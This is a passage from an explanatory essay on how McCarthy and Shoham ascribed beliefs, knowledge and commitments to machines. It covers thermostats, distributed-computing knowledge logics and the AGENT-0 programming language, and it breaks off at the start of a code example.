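### Why McCarthy did not define belief through behaviour

Many philosophers of the time preferred to define mental qualities through behaviour, so that believing a room is cold means acting, or being disposed to act, in certain ways. McCarthy wanted structural definitions, which refer to the state of the system. He granted that behavioural definitions are cautious, since they don't postulate hidden states that science may never observe, but he thought scientists had learned more by being bold and taking back their mistakes.

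One of McCarthy's objections was that a mental quality may not show in behaviour because another prevents it. For example, you may think I am thick-headed but be too polite to say so. We could add "unless you are being polite" to the definition, but politeness is itself a mental quality that needs defining. McCarthy also imagined a strict behaviourist who tries to understand an electronic computer by defining its qualities one by one through its behaviour, and gets nowhere. The behaviourist would have to postulate a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input and output together, and then compare the resulting predictions with experiment.

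McCarthy's decisive argument drew on how programs are designed. Programmers build certain mental qualities into a program to produce a desired behaviour. They could have produced the same behaviour in other ways, and sometimes the program doesn't behave as they intended, so the qualities can't simply be the behaviour. McCarthy later illustrated this with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One considers the possible moves and their results, while the other looks up each position in a table. Both make exactly the same moves, but only the first has his simple kind of free will.

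Behaviour can still be good evidence of structure. McCarthy proposed an experiment to find out whether apes compare the consequences of their actions. An ape chooses which way to send a prize, which then bounces off six baffles that determine whether the ape or a rival gets it. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them succeeds on the other 32 without more trial and error, it is reasonable to conclude that it follows the bounces in its mind and has not just memorised the right action for each arrangement.

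### Judging a whole set of beliefs

If we know how a machine works, we can write a rule for which beliefs to ascribe to it in each state. McCarthy wrote such a rule as a belief predicate, *B*(*s*,*p*), which means that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. For the delivery program, *B*(*s*,"the bakery is shut") might be true for every state *s* in which a certain bit is 1.

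This rule works for only one program, because in another the same bit might record whether the van has fuel. A general definition would need a single predicate *B*(*W*,*M*,*s*,*p*) that covers every machine *M* in every world *W*. McCarthy didn't see how to write one and thought it was impossible. He instead proposed a test for belief predicates, β(*W*,*M*,*B*), which holds when *B* is a good notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. *B* is good if the beliefs it ascribes agree with our ideas of what the machine would believe, whether or not those beliefs are true. He called this a second-order structural definition, because it applies to a predicate and not directly to the machine's states.

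Choosing a belief predicate is like choosing a seating plan for a wedding. No rule fixes the right chair for a particular guest, but the hosts can judge a whole plan by whether it separates people who have quarrelled and keeps families together. There may be no good plan, or several. If every good plan puts the bride's mother at the top table, we can say that she belongs there. McCarthy likewise held that a machine believes *p* in state *s* if all the reasonably good predicates ascribe that belief to it, though such predicates might not have much in common. Functionalists use a related device, the Ramsey sentence, to define a set of mental terms together.

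The sentences *p* belong to a language that we choose for our convenience. McCarthy did not assume that the machine contains these sentences in any form, so he could ascribe beliefs to dogs and corporations without supposing that they think in English.

McCarthy listed seven criteria for a good belief predicate:

1. Obvious consequences. The beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of the others. If the delivery program believes that all shops on Mill Street are shut and that the bakery is on Mill Street, it should believe that the bakery is shut.
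2. Reasonable change. New beliefs should follow from old ones, at least plausibly, or arrive through observation or messages. The set shouldn't change too quickly.
3. Consistency. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, though we may sometimes have to ascribe contradictory beliefs to machines, as we do to people.
4. Rational action. If some of the beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better.
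5. Sincere communication. What the machine asserts should be among its beliefs, unless we are ascribing to it a goal that involves lying.
6. Introspection. Sometimes we will want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own state, such as the belief that it doesn't know how to get to Boston.
7. Economy. We should ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the machine's behaviour and changes of state. A predicate that suits a whole family of machines is also better than one that suits a single machine.

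Economy prevents the other criteria from being too permissive. Without it, we could say that a stone believes it should lie still and acts accordingly. A predicate that ascribes no beliefs to the stone explains its behaviour equally well, so we should prefer the predicate without beliefs. In general, *B*₁ is better than *B*₂ if it ascribes only some of the beliefs that *B*₂ does and explains everything *B*₂ explains.

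The criteria can also conflict. Adding obvious consequences makes the set of beliefs larger, which goes against economy, and McCarthy gave no rule for balancing the two. He thought further work would make the criteria somewhat more precise, but that they should remain rather vague because we want to apply "belief" to a family of cases.

They also raise a problem for his account of free action. Suppose the time-sharing system believes that a user has exhausted his quota and that it should refuse anyone who has. To test whether its refusal was free, we change the belief "I should refuse him now" to its opposite and leave the other beliefs alone. But the other beliefs obviously imply that it should refuse, so the new set is inconsistent. We can still ask what the program would do if we altered the record of its conclusion, but it is less clear that the altered program would have a reasonable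 set of beliefs.

### The thermostat

McCarthy tried the criteria on a thermostat, partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy to ascribe beliefs to machines. He admitted that we can understand a thermostat well without ascribing beliefs to it, but he chose it because its simplicity makes it clearer what the ascription involves.

The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. In between, it leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy's simplest predicate ascribes one of three beliefs to it at a time: "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". He also ascribed one goal, "The room should be OK". The criteria apply to this predicate as follows:

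| Criterion | Result for the thermostat |
|---|---|
| Obvious consequences | Hardly tested, because the thermostat does no reasoning |
| Reasonable change | Met: each new belief comes from an observation of the temperature |
| Consistency | Met: it has only one of the three beliefs at a time |
| Rational action | Met: it switches the heat in ways that serve its goal |
| Sincere communication | Hardly tested, because it sends only commands |
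| Introspection | Nothing to ascribe: it has no beliefs about its beliefs |
| Economy | Met: three beliefs and a goal account for the switching |

The thermostat passes, but three of the seven criteria have almost nothing to test. It is consistent because it never has two beliefs that could conflict. The economy criterion rules out ascribing more beliefs to it. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, since such beliefs would explain nothing that it does.

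McCarthy also considered a slightly richer predicate, which ascribes one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure whether this or the simpler predicate was better for ordinary purposes. But to allow for errors in the thermometer, we need to ascribe a fallible belief about the actual temperature.

McCarthy claimed only a modest benefit for ascribing beliefs to thermostats. The main gain comes when we consider thermostats as a class, because the beliefs we ascribe to them vary less than the mechanisms they use to measure and represent temperature. He did not think complexity alone makes something a believer. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but it is hard to find beliefs or goals that would suit a car.

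McCarthy also denied that the thermostat must understand the concept of "too cold" to believe that the room is too cold. A person who thinks the room is too cold can usually also think that the soup is too cold, or that the room is too small. The thermostat has no separate parts that stand for "room" and "cold" and that it could combine in new ways. It has one state, which we match with a whole sentence of our language. Critics can reasonably ask whether that is enough for belief, and the philosopher John Searle later made the thermostat a target of his attack on this approach.

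### Stuck valves and cut wires

Ascribing beliefs is more informative when something goes wrong. McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another that controlled when the furnace heated the water. One day it was too hot upstairs, which could have meant that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck.

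This case supports ascribing beliefs better than the ordinary thermostat does. As with the time-sharing system, the suspected beliefs were guesses that could be tested, and here both guesses were wrong, whether or not the family found them convenient.

The house example also shows when not to ascribe a belief. The system couldn't shut off the hot water, but McCarthy saw no reason to say that it knew this. It also had no way to report the failure or adapt to it. The family adapted by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting the two parts warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, but lacked the knowledge or the will. If a more advanced system checked whether its actions had succeeded, we would have reason to ascribe to it beliefs about its own failures.

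McCarthy's other, harder case is a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. It no longer does anything that serves its goal, so it seems to fail the criterion of rational action. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone repair it. His "excuse", as he called it, was that we are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts.

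McCarthy's account of counterfactuals offers a better justification. In a theory of heating systems, the sensor and the wires are separate components, so we can imagine the wires intact without changing the sensor. If the thermostat would then turn on the heat in a cold room, there is a good sense in which it still registers the cold. This holds whether or not anyone plans to repair it, but only if we treat the thermostat as part of a heating system. Someone who knew only its physics might have no reason to imagine those wires intact rather than any others.

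### McCarthy's replies to Ryle and Davidson

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle said that nobody could or should define mental qualities in terms of the states of a machine. McCarthy described his paper as partly an attempt to do so. He thought Ryle had assumed that such a definition must be first-order, like a rule that picks out the states in which any machine believes that it is raining, and that it must refer to the state of the world rather than to an approximate theory of it. Without these assumptions, Ryle's objections don't rule out definitions like McCarthy's.

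Donald Davidson's "The Material Mind" (1973) presented a more specific challenge by imagining an artificial man whose physical structure we know in full. Davidson argued that we still couldn't define the man's mental qualities physically, and concluded that there is no important sense in which psychology can be reduced to the physical sciences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, he still held that thoughts and actions must be physical, but that no exceptionless laws could predict or explain them.

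McCarthy replied that psychology is irreducible in one sense, but for a much simpler reason. Basic neurophysiology allows any mental structure, just as physics allows any information-processing system, so neither is enough to determine which ones exist. Computer science is no more reducible to physics than psychology is, and nobody finds that mysterious. McCarthy took Davidson's stronger claim about the artificial man to show only that mental qualities have no first-order structural definitions. He agreed with that, but thought the argument did not apply to second-order definitions. He guessed that many arguments against reducing the mind to physics would prove to be sketches of a proof that mental concepts need higher-order definitions.

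McCarthy hoped for a theorem that some second-order definitions can't be replaced by first-order ones, but he did not have one. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1985) agreed with Davidson that psychology can't be reduced to physics, but pointed out that Davidson had proved nothing in detail. Suppes also doubted Davidson's contrast between the two sciences, since physicists too study systems that are neither closed nor deterministic.

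Davidson could also answer that McCarthy's criteria are not physical. To apply β, we have to judge whether a change of belief is reasonable and whether an action is rational, and "reasonable" and "rational" are not terms from physics. That seems right, but it is a weak objection to McCarthy, who said he was asking the converse of the reductionist's question. He wanted to know how to ascribe mental qualities to physical systems, not how to replace those qualities with physical ones. Davidson and McCarthy could both be right if every belief is a physical state of some machine or person, but we can identify beliefs only by standards that come from outside physics.

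### A fact about the machine or about the description?

Once we have chosen a belief predicate, what the thermostat believes depends on its state. It believes that the room is too cold when its mechanism is in one position and not when it is in another, regardless of what anyone finds useful. Which predicates are good also depends partly on the machine. The beliefs that suit a thermostat would not suit a stone, because a stone doesn't regulate the temperature.

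But the standards for a good predicate come from us. McCarthy required the ascribed beliefs to agree with our ideas of what the machine would believe. This resembles his distinction between questions internal to an approximate theory and the external question of whether to accept the theory. People who disagree about whether thermostats really have beliefs could still agree, within the theory, that this thermostat's belief about the room is false.

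McCarthy later wrote that regarding a concept as intrinsically approximate differs from regarding it as fully defined by nature or by human convention. In his best example, Mount Everest, nobody can say exactly which rocks and ice belong to the mountain, and people might draw its boundary in incompatible ways, yet it is definitely true that climbers reached the top in 1953. McCarthy held that "X believes P" is also approximate, both in what counts as believing and in what exactly X believes, and that this will be true for robots too. A vague boundary is therefore no reason to deny that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. But we still need some reason to think the thermostat is a clear case of belief, as the summit is clearly part of Everest.

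A description may also be appropriate only for people who know very little. McCarthy's *Notes on Approximate Theories* (1980) discuss the claim that the United States disapproved of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. This might be the best way for an Afghan who can't name any American to express what he knows, but it would be inappropriate for anyone who knows more. If machine beliefs are like this, they are closer to a convenience than to a fact. List, by contrast, argues in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that free will is a real higher-level phenomenon because it is indispensable. The same argument would support beliefs in a complicated time-sharing system much better than in a thermostat, since McCarthy said that we can study thermostats without ascribing beliefs to them.

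McCarthy distinguished two ways to make an approximate concept more precise. We can refine our concept of a lemon by learning more about lemons, because they form a natural kind with facts left to discover. We can refine our concept of taxable income by learning the law, but only up to a point, after which a court or legislature has to define it further. The choice between McCarthy's two predicates for the thermostat seems closer to the taxable income case. Both describe the same mechanism correctly, and taking the thermostat apart would not tell us whether it has one belief, about the room, or two, about what the temperature is and what it should be.

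## Shoham's conditions for calling a machine state a belief

McCarthy left people some freedom in choosing which beliefs to ascribe to a machine. Yoav Shoham made that choice part of his definition of an agent in *Agent-oriented programming*, where an agent is an entity whose state someone views as consisting of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. He complained that researchers used the word "agent" in so many ways that it meant nothing without an explanation. Most agreed only that an agent runs continuously, without constant human guidance, in surroundings that contain other agents.

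Agenthood is therefore, in Shoham's phrase, "in the mind of the programmer". A component is an agent because somebody has chosen to analyse and control it in mental terms. If two engineers look after identical lifts, and only one of them thinks of her lift as believing that someone is waiting on the third floor, then only her lift is an agent by Shoham's definition. The definition can depend on the engineer's view because Shoham was describing a style of programming rather than a physical property such as temperature.

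Shoham also required precise definitions of an agent's mental components, such as belief. We can choose whether to describe a machine in these terms, but once a term is defined, whether it applies depends on the machine.

### The light switch

Shoham held that we can describe anything in mental terms, though it is not always worth doing. For example, we can treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it.

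This description is coherent, and we can extend it to mistakes. If someone's rucksack brushes against the switch and the light comes on, we can say the switch wrongly concluded that somebody wanted light. But Shoham judged that the mental description "does not buy us anything", because anyone who knows that the switch opens and closes a gap in a wire can already predict all this, including the effect of the rucksack.

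Shoham added that people tend to give up such explanations as they learn more. Children of about four to six may say that clouds move because they follow us around, but stop saying so as they get older. Scientists likewise replaced theological notions with mathematical ones over the centuries. Shoham said that mental descriptions are often most convenient for systems we understand less well, such as robots and people. But they can also be justified when we understand the mechanism, and his best example concerns computers whose designers know exactly how they work.

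### Stones, cars and thermostats

Shoham quoted McCarthy's passage on legitimacy and usefulness to support his view. He also credited McCarthy and Daniel Dennett with the earlier claim that we can in principle ascribe mental states to anything. Dennett proposed that we predict systems by treating them as rational agents.

McCarthy took a narrower position in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He said he would be liberal in ascribing some mental qualities to primitive machines, but conservative in his criteria for ascribing any particular one. Under his criteria, stones have no beliefs, and he found it hard to ascribe any to cars or, perhaps, to a computer's basic hardware without its program.

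McCarthy and Shoham would therefore object differently to someone who says a stone believes it should lie still. McCarthy could say that she has ascribed the wrong beliefs to it, while Shoham could say only that she has no good reason to talk this way.

Although Shoham allowed more than McCarthy in principle, he was stricter in practice. He distinguished between what we can describe in mental terms and what we are justified in describing that way, and he thought a justified description must help someone analyse or design the machine. McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat even though nobody needs to do so to understand how it works. By Shoham's standard, an engineer who has no use for those beliefs presumably isn't justified in ascribing them.

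McCarthy later moved closer to Shoham's position. In *Ascriptionism* (1983), an unpublished draft, he wrote that things have mental properties only in the sense that we can usefully ascribe them. He also thought philosophers wasted their time looking for the limits of the concept of belief. A child who says "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand" has no definition of belief and might be puzzled by unusual cases, but the remark still helps make sense of what Fido does. McCarthy recommended studying the cases on which almost everyone agrees. If he was right, it doesn't matter much whether cars have beliefs. But people disagree about computers too, so his advice doesn't settle whether computers have beliefs.

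### Names that assume too much

If we can describe anything as having beliefs, a programmer might call any part of a program a belief. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had already warned in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND assumes what he ought to show, and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts that Melanie Mitchell later included such names in her list of fallacies about AI.

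*Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. A program represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second symbol G1073, the program works exactly as before, but we can read in it only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, because we had been supplying the rest from the English words.

Shoham accepted the warning. If the labels were arbitrary, he wrote, we could just as well swap "belief" and "commitment", or call the two components F112 and F358. In a well-designed program, swapping the labels should cause confusion. Suppose a delivery program has a list of beliefs, including "the bakery is shut", and a list of commitments, including "be at the greengrocer's at ten". It removes a belief when a message contradicts it and acts on a commitment when it is due. An engineer who mistook the beliefs for commitments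 would wrongly expect the program to try to make "the bakery is shut" true.

### The three conditions

To rule out arbitrary labels, Shoham proposed three conditions for ascribing a mental quality such as belief to a component of a machine:

1. There is a precise theory of the quality, whose terms have clear meanings and which corresponds to the way people ordinarily use the word.
2. Someone has demonstrated that the component obeys the theory.
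3. Someone has demonstrated that the theory plays a nontrivial role in analysing or designing the machine.

Shoham borrowed McDermott's slogan "No Notation without Denotation" for the first condition and coined "No Notation without Exploitation" for the third. The light switch could probably meet the first two conditions, since we could write a small theory of belief that it obeys, but it fails the third.

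The second condition concerns facts about the machine, but the third also depends on what its designers know and need, which makes it an odd condition for having a belief. If a component obeys the theory on Tuesday, but nobody finds a use for the theory until Thursday, it would be strange to say the component acquired its beliefs on Thursday. The third condition makes more sense as a rule about when to ascribe beliefs, which is how Shoham presented it.

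### A sender and a receiver

Shoham's model case came from distributed computing, where computers work together by exchanging messages. Each computer must act on its own information because it can't observe the whole system, so designers often reason about what each one knows. For example, they say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its message has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) pointed out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that formal proofs traditionally avoided any mention of knowledge, which made them harder to follow.

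To make such reasoning precise, researchers distinguish the local state of each process from the global state, which consists of all the local states together with the state of the environment. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) defined a process as knowing a fact in a given global state if the fact is true in every possible global state in which the process has the same local state.

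Suppose a sender holds a bit, 0 or 1, and sends it to a receiver over a link that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender's local state is its bit, and the receiver's local state is what it has received. The system has four possible global states:

| Global state | Does the receiver know the bit? | Does the sender know that the receiver knows? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, nothing received) | No | No |
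| (0, received 0) | Yes | No |
| (1, nothing received) | No | No |
| (1, received 1) | Yes | No |

A receiver that has received nothing is in the same local state whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it doesn't know the bit. If it has received a 0, the only possible global state is (0, received 0), so it knows that the bit is 0. If the sender's bit is 0, the sender's local state is the same in (0, nothing received) and (0, received 0). The receiver knows the bit in only one of these, so the sender doesn't know that the receiver knows it.

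An acknowledgement solves the sender's problem. Suppose the receiver sends one only after the bit arrives, and the sender records it. The receiver then has the bit in every global state in which the sender has recorded an acknowledgement, so the sender knows that the receiver knows. But the link can lose acknowledgements too, so the receiver doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived. The sender could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it wouldn't know whether that message had arrived. Halpern and Moses proved that without guaranteed communication, a group can't attain common knowledge, in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

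What a process knows also depends on its surroundings. Suppose we replace the link with one that sometimes turns a 1 into a 0. Now (1, received 0) is also possible, so a receiver that has received a 0 no longer knows the bit, though its local state is the same. This dependence doesn't make a process's knowledge unreal, since human knowledge can depend on surroundings too. A traveller who reads the time from a station clock knows the time only if the clock is working.

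### How this knowledge differs from ours

Knowledge defined in this way satisfies a set of logical rules called S5. Four of its properties follow directly from the definition:

- **Truth.** A process knows only true things, because the actual global state is always among those that match its local state.
- **Closure.** A process knows everything that follows from what it knows. If several facts hold in every matching state, so do their consequences.
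- **Positive introspection.** If a process knows something, it knows that it knows it. The set of matching states is the same from the standpoint of each state in the set.
- **Negative introspection.** If a process doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't, for the same reason. A receiver that has received nothing knows that it doesn't know the bit.

The first property fits people well, but the other three don't. Someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether 2,147,483,647 is prime, although the answer follows from the rules. A nervous student may know the date of a battle without realising that she knows it. A man who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't know that the capital is Canberra, and he is unaware that he doesn't know this.

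Shoham thought these differences were harmless in the distributed systems studied so far, because what the processors knew was so simple that designers could ignore the effort of reasoning. They could be serious elsewhere, as in cryptography. Many codes are secure only because nobody can find the prime factors of certain large numbers in a reasonable time. The factors follow from the number, so closure implies that an eavesdropper who knows the number also knows its factors and has broken the code. Shoham therefore left users of a theory to judge whether it was close enough to common sense for their purposes.

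S5 is also incomplete for some systems. Fagin and colleagues imagined two robots, Alice and Bob, who observe the weather, then discuss it honestly and forget nothing. Alice doesn't know whether it is raining, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows this, or it is dry and Bob doesn't know that it is dry. S5 allows this state of knowledge, but these robots can't reach it. If it were dry, neither robot would know it. Bob could then tell Alice that he doesn't know that it is raining, and she could conclude that it is dry. But the robots can't discover that it is dry just by talking if neither knew it beforehand, so it must be raining. Since Alice's information is compatible only with rain, she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she doesn't know.

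Suppose the fact in question is whether the line between them works. Alice sends "Hello" and doesn't know whether it arrived. If the line works, Bob knows that it does. If it doesn't, he can't tell a broken line from one that Alice hasn't used. Alice is now in the kind of state that was impossible when the fact was about the weather. Shoham's second condition is therefore a substantive requirement, because we have to study how a system works before we can tell which rules of knowledge it obeys.

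### Doing without the word "knows"

Shoham admitted that the logic of knowledge was "in principle dispensable". A designer could replace the statement that the receiver knows the bit is 0 with the statement that the bit is 0 in every possible global state in which the receiver's local state is what it is now. To say that the sender knows the receiver knows the bit, the designer would have to consider every global state that matches the sender's local state and then, for each of these, every global state in which the receiver's local state is the same. Shoham thought that such statements would become complex and that designers would lose their intuitive grasp of them. He said that logics of knowledge had proved invaluable in practice.

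This admission does little to show that the knowledge is unreal. Shoham could do without the word "knows" because he could say exactly what it stood for, just as a physicist could do without the word "temperature". Once we specify the possible global states, it is a fact about the system that the receiver knows the bit, as Shoham defines knowing. We can still ask whether that definition captures what we mean by "knowledge".

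Thinking about knowledge also helps designers. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) describes a link on which every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. A sender that repeats its bit every round until it receives an acknowledgement will send it ten times, because the bit and the acknowledgement take five rounds each. A designer could instead tell the sender to stop once it knows that the receiver has the bit. The sender then sends the bit only five times, because it can work out when the first copy has arrived.

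More generally, an agent that must act only when a condition holds has to know that the condition holds when it acts. *Unbeatable Consensus* (2014) uses this principle to construct new protocols by which computers agree on a value. Suppose a sender must never delete its bit unless the receiver has it, and the sender's local state determines what it does. If the sender deletes the bit in one global state, it also deletes it in every global state where its local state is the same. The receiver must therefore have the bit in all of those states, which is what it means for the sender to know that the receiver has it. Any correct protocol satisfies this condition, whether or not its designer thought about knowledge.

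In *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*, Shoham found it curious that everyday intuition had been a good guide to these formal notions in some limited applications, since the definitions fall far short of the words' full meaning. Intuition can also mislead, as it did with the rule that a sender should keep sending a bit only until it knows that the receiver will eventually get it. No protocol can follow this rule on a link that always delivers messages. If the sender is about to send the bit, it already knows that the bit will arrive, so under the rule it should not send it. If it is never going to send the bit, the bit will never arrive, so under the rule it should send it. Halpern and Moses admitted that the rule had appeared in a draft of a book they wrote with Fagin and Vardi, and that they took several months to notice the problem. They solved it with a counterfactual rule, under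 which the sender stops if the bit would arrive even without another message.

### From knowledge to belief

Shoham's model case concerns knowledge. Under Fagin and colleagues' definition, a process can't know anything false, so the definition can't also serve for belief, which can be false. Shoham thought distributed computing had given the logic of knowledge a concrete basis in the possible states of processors, and he listed a similar basis for belief and commitment as work still to be done.

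Halpern and Moses (2018) described one way to do this for belief. They ranked a system's possible histories by likelihood, with those in which every process follows its protocol as the most likely. A process believes whatever holds in the most likely histories compatible with its local state. Suppose errors are rare on the link that sometimes turns a 1 into a 0. Then a receiver that has received a 0 believes that the bit is 0, and is occasionally wrong. But the receiver's beliefs now depend on the ranking, which somebody has to choose. A ranking based on how often the link makes errors would be less arbitrary than one chosen to suit the designer.

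### Circuits that store no sentences

Shoham's conditions do not require a machine to store sentences. Fagin and colleagues contrasted two ways of ascribing knowledge to machines. In the older approach, researchers looked at the information in data structures, such as logical formulas held in memory. In the situated automata approach, which Stanley Rosenschein introduced and developed with Leslie Kaelbling, they looked at the information the machine's state carries about its surroundings.

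A robot lawnmower might have a circuit whose output is 1 only while something is pressing on the front bumper. In every possible global state in which the output is 1, something is in front of the mower, so by the definition above the circuit knows that there is an obstacle, even though no part of it stores the sentence "There is an obstacle". Fagin and colleagues called this notion of knowledge external, because a process can't use it to answer questions. It is meant for designers reasoning about the system. As Shoham described it, a designer working with situated automata writes a high-level program in terms of knowledge, and a compiler turns the program into a low-level description of a device, such as a Boolean circuit.

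This definition applies very widely. If a tree can have fifty rings only when it is at least fifty years old, a tree with fifty rings knows that it is at least fifty. Likewise, if a stone can be warm only when something has heated it, a warm stone knows that something has heated it. McCarthy wanted stones to have no beliefs, but this definition gives them knowledge. That suits Shoham's claim that we can describe anything in mental terms, but it means he must rely mostly on his third condition to distinguish the lawnmower from the stone. The lawnmower meets that condition because an engineer has some use for its knowledge.

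Shoham also wanted to reverse the compiler's work by starting with an ordinary device and producing a mental description of it, which he called "agentification". Programs in AGENT-0, the programming language he designed, contain explicit beliefs and commitments, but the cars, cameras, digital watches and spreadsheets he hoped to control in the same way do not. He expected the general problem to be difficult and said he had not yet done substantial work on it. He asked, "who is to say where in the camera lie the beliefs?" They might lie in the state of one component or in a complicated sequence of changes. He thought it would be more fruitful if someone first specified where some of the beliefs were, for example by saying what the camera believes when its light meter gives a certain reading.

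## AGENT-0, a language whose programs have beliefs and commitments

Researchers in distributed computing used the word "knows" to analyse systems that did not need the word to run. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham wanted to put such words into the programming language. A programmer would build a machine out of beliefs and commitments, so nobody would have to look for these in the finished machine.

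Shoham presented agent-oriented programming as a special case of object-oriented programming, in which a programmer builds a system from modules that each handle messages in their own way. An ordinary module can hold any data and send any kind of message, whereas an agent's state consists of components such as beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and its messages have types such as informing, requesting and promising. Shoham took these types from speech act theory, which treats speaking as a form of action.

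A complete system would have a formal language for describing mental states, a programming language faithful to it, and a way to turn ordinary devices into agents. AGENT-0 was a first, deliberately simple version of the programming language.

### Belief, obligation, decision and capability

Shoham started from the informal view that past events and agents' present actions together determine the future. The past alone does not determine whether a robot raises its arm, because that also depends on what the robot decides. Its beliefs limit its decisions but don't fully determine them. For example, if it believes that it can't fit through a doorway, it won't decide to go through.

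The formal language has four operators. Shoham wrote the agents and times as small raised and lowered letters, but they also fit on one line:

| Operator | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| B(*a*,*t*,*p*) | At time *t*, agent *a* believes that *p* |
| OBL(*a*,*b*,*t*,*p*) | At time *t*, agent *a* is obligated, or committed, to agent *b* that *p* |
| DEC(*a*,*t*,*p*) | At time *t*, agent *a* has decided that *p* |
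| CAN(*a*,*t*,*p*) | At time *t*, agent *a* is capable of making *p* true |

The fact *p* has its own time, since an agent can believe something on Monday about Friday. Shoham's robot can be able at time 5 to ensure that the door is open at time 8, but no longer able to by time 6. Operators can also contain one another, so at time 3 Ann may believe that at time 10 Bob will believe that Ann liked him at time 7.

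Shoham defined decision as commitment to oneself, so DEC(*a*,*t*,*p*) means OBL(*a*,*a*,*t*,*p*). He used the word narrowly, remarking that most of us can decide to own a new pair of shoes but few can decide to own a yacht. He took no position on whether capability is mental.

McCarthy's *B*(*s*,*p*) assigns beliefs to a state of an existing machine, whereas Shoham's B describes what an agent believes without referring to a machine state. The programmer has to supply a state that matches the description.

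### What the theory requires of an agent

So far, nothing makes these operators resemble belief or commitment. Shoham therefore added constraints:

- An agent's beliefs at any one time are consistent with each other. So are its commitments, including those to different agents.
- Agents commit themselves in good faith. If *a* is committed to *p*, then *a* believes that it is able to make *p* true and that *p* will be true.
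- Agents are aware of their own commitments. An agent that has a commitment believes that it has it, and an agent that lacks one believes that it lacks it. Agents need not be aware of commitments that others have made to them.
- Beliefs and commitments persist. An agent gives up a belief only when it learns something that contradicts it. It keeps a commitment unless the other party releases it or it realises that it can't deliver.

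One of Shoham's scenarios shows why persistence matters. A welding robot called Calvin has promised to weld ten cars for Alfred. Brenda asks it to commit to welding four of hers that day as well, and Calvin replies that this would conflict with its promise. She asks Alfred to release Calvin, but he refuses. If Calvin had only decided to weld the ten cars, it could have cancelled without asking anyone, because a decision is a commitment to oneself. Brenda then goes through the program that coordinates the plant, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars first. The constraints don't cover this case, since Alfred has not released Calvin and Calvin could still have welded his cars first.

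Human promises don't obey these constraints either. A man who has promised to attend two weddings on the same afternoon is committed to both, and if he forgets one he is still bound by it. Shoham expected the match with common sense to be only approximate. He thought different applications would need different constraints, and that his own were weak but sufficient to justify the terminology.

### Agents without desires

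Shoham deliberately left motivation, including desire, off the list, whereas McCarthy ascribed a goal even to the thermostat. Shoham also did not assume that agents act in their own interests. If somebody says that an airline's program wants to please its passengers, nothing in Shoham's theory corresponds to that desire.

Most related work did include motivation. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had built a logic of belief and goals, in which an agent's goals are the desires it has chosen to pursue. Shoham pointed out that in his theory an agent that decides on something believes it will happen, whereas in theirs an agent that believes something also has it as a goal, because the futures it chooses are always among those it considers possible. An agent that believes the sun will rise tomorrow has therefore "chosen" the sunrise in Cohen and Levesque's sense, but has not decided on it in Shoham's.

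The belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition adds a third attitude, intention. Thomas, in *A Survey of Agent-Oriented Programming*, traces the tradition to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that beliefs and desires are not enough without intentions. Rao and Georgeff, in *BDI Agents*, gave an engineering reason, using an air-traffic system then under test at Sydney airport. The wind may change while the system is working out the best landing order, or while aircraft are following it. Recalculating at every step takes too long, but sticking to the original plan is dangerous. The system therefore stores its chosen course of action, which Rao and Georgeff called its intentions, and reconsiders it only when something important changes.

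Designers can choose how readily such a system drops its commitments. A "blindly committed" agent rejects any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent can drop a commitment because its beliefs have changed, and an "open-minded" agent can also drop one because its desires have changed.

### The interpreter

An AGENT-0 program does not list the actions that the agent will take. It gives the agent's capabilities and initial beliefs, together with rules for making commitments. A separate program, the interpreter, does the rest by repeating two steps at regular intervals:

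1. It reads the new messages and updates the agent's beliefs and commitments.
2. It carries out the commitments that have now fallen due.

An AGENT-0 agent has separate databases for its beliefs, commitments and capabilities. Each belief states that a simple fact, such as Smith being an employee of Acme, is true or false at a given time. Each commitment pairs an action with the agent to whom it is owed. Each capability pairs an action with a condition. For example, a robot might be able to rotate its wheelbase provided it is not committed to servicing the wheelbase at the same time.

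Here is one of Shoham's commitment rules, where a question mark indicates a blank that the interpreter can fill in:

```
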